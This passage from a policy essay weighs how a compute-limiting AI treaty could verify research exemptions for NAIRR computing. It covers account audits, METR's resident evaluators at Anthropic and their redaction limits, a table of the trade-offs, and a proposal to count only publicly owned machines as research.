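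The difficulty is deciding how much the audit should cover. An audit limited to NAIRR accounts would intrude little and would help catch a company that claimed unused research hours, but it couldn't show what the company's other chips were doing. An audit of every chip would show that, but a company is unlikely to open its whole business to inspectors in return for the goodwill from a $20 million gift.

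CloudBank may have a better chance of getting the narrow version, because it is a paying customer. The broad version would probably require a law that applies to companies whether or not they donate.

### Resident examiners

Outside examiners could also work inside the companies, as some now do at Anthropic. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had office space, company equipment and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks.

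In some ways this is more access than a nuclear inspector gets, and it has already extended to computing. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data that included training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, which suggests that such an examination needn't be enormous.

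It still differs from treaty inspection in several ways, the most important being that METR is there by invitation. A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Throwing METR out would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation, but no rule would prevent it. Governments don't have a general right of access either. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

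Anthropic can't veto the examiners' findings, but it can also require redactions in categories set in advance, and EconoTimes notes that the company decides what falls into them. METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's October statement gives "compute or training information" as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, but a limit on computing would depend on that information.

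A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

Confidential disclosure would be closer to how a treaty works, since nuclear inspectors also see things they don't publish. But if a company won't readily share such evidence with a committee in Britain, a US ally, it will be far more reluctant to share it with inspectors who answer partly to China.

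METR's experience may still be useful to anyone designing a treaty. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with details of unreleased models restricted to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support resident evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Giving evaluators a legal right of entry would remove the biggest difference between their work and treaty inspection. To satisfy a rival state, they would also have to answer to an international body and account for chips as well as assess the risks of models.

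### What the repairs would cost

| Repair | Users' privacy | Trade secrets | Companies' willingness to donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour format | Low; shows when a team worked and at what scale | Low for clouds, high for model companies | Little effect on clouds; some model companies might leave |
| Signed records | Low for hours alone, higher if the chip logs details of its work | Low to moderate, depending on the detail | Companies might withhold machines that are hard to adapt |
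| Audit of NAIRR accounts | Moderate; auditors might see research data unless the agreement excludes it | Moderate | Some donors would probably accept it |
| Audit of every chip | High; covers unrelated customers | High | Few companies would accept it as a condition of giving |
| Resident examiners | Moderate to high; staff may come across customers' data | High | Small donors might find it out of proportion to the gift |

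The easier repairs mostly deal with dishonest users and with companies that exaggerate research use. Only examiners or auditors from outside the country would do much about collusion between a government and a company, and companies would resist these repairs most. It makes sense for a programme that depends on donations to adopt the chip-hour format and the narrow audit for domestic reasons, and to leave the rest to treaty negotiators.

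### Counting only public machines as research

A treaty could avoid much of the problem by counting only publicly owned machines as research computing. Researchers could still use donated machines, but the hours would count as ordinary use by the company that ran them. Computing bought through CloudBank would be counted the same way, since cloud companies own the machines.

Under this rule, a company would gain nothing by labelling its own training run as NAIRR research. Inspectors would have a short list of exempt machines to visit, many with logs of individual jobs, and NSF could write inspection rights into the awards that fund the university systems. The exemption would also cover fairly little computing power. The pilot's five public H100-class systems have 1,360 such chips, which together would need about seven months of nonstop work to perform 10^25 FLOP. The largest system, with 608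 chips, would need about 16 months.

The list would, however, have to be deliberately short. Some Department of Energy laboratories have much larger supercomputers and also work on nuclear weapons, so a rival state would object to exempting their machines without inspection. Public ownership also makes it easier for a government to cheat, since it no longer needs a company's help. The rule would remove deception by companies but not by governments, and inspectors would still need their own meters at the exempt sites.

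Researchers might also lose some donated computing. If the treaty capped each company's total computing, every donated hour would count towards the donor's cap, and companies near the cap would probably donate less. Public centres could replace some of the lost GPU time, but not lost access to a company's model.

If the treaty capped only the size of single training runs, researchers would not need an exemption. The awards described in the pilot's public documents are all far below 10^25 FLOP, so companies could declare award holders along with their other small customers, and researchers could carry on as before. This design seems better if negotiators have the choice, because a research exemption would give governments and companies a reason to mislabel their work as research.
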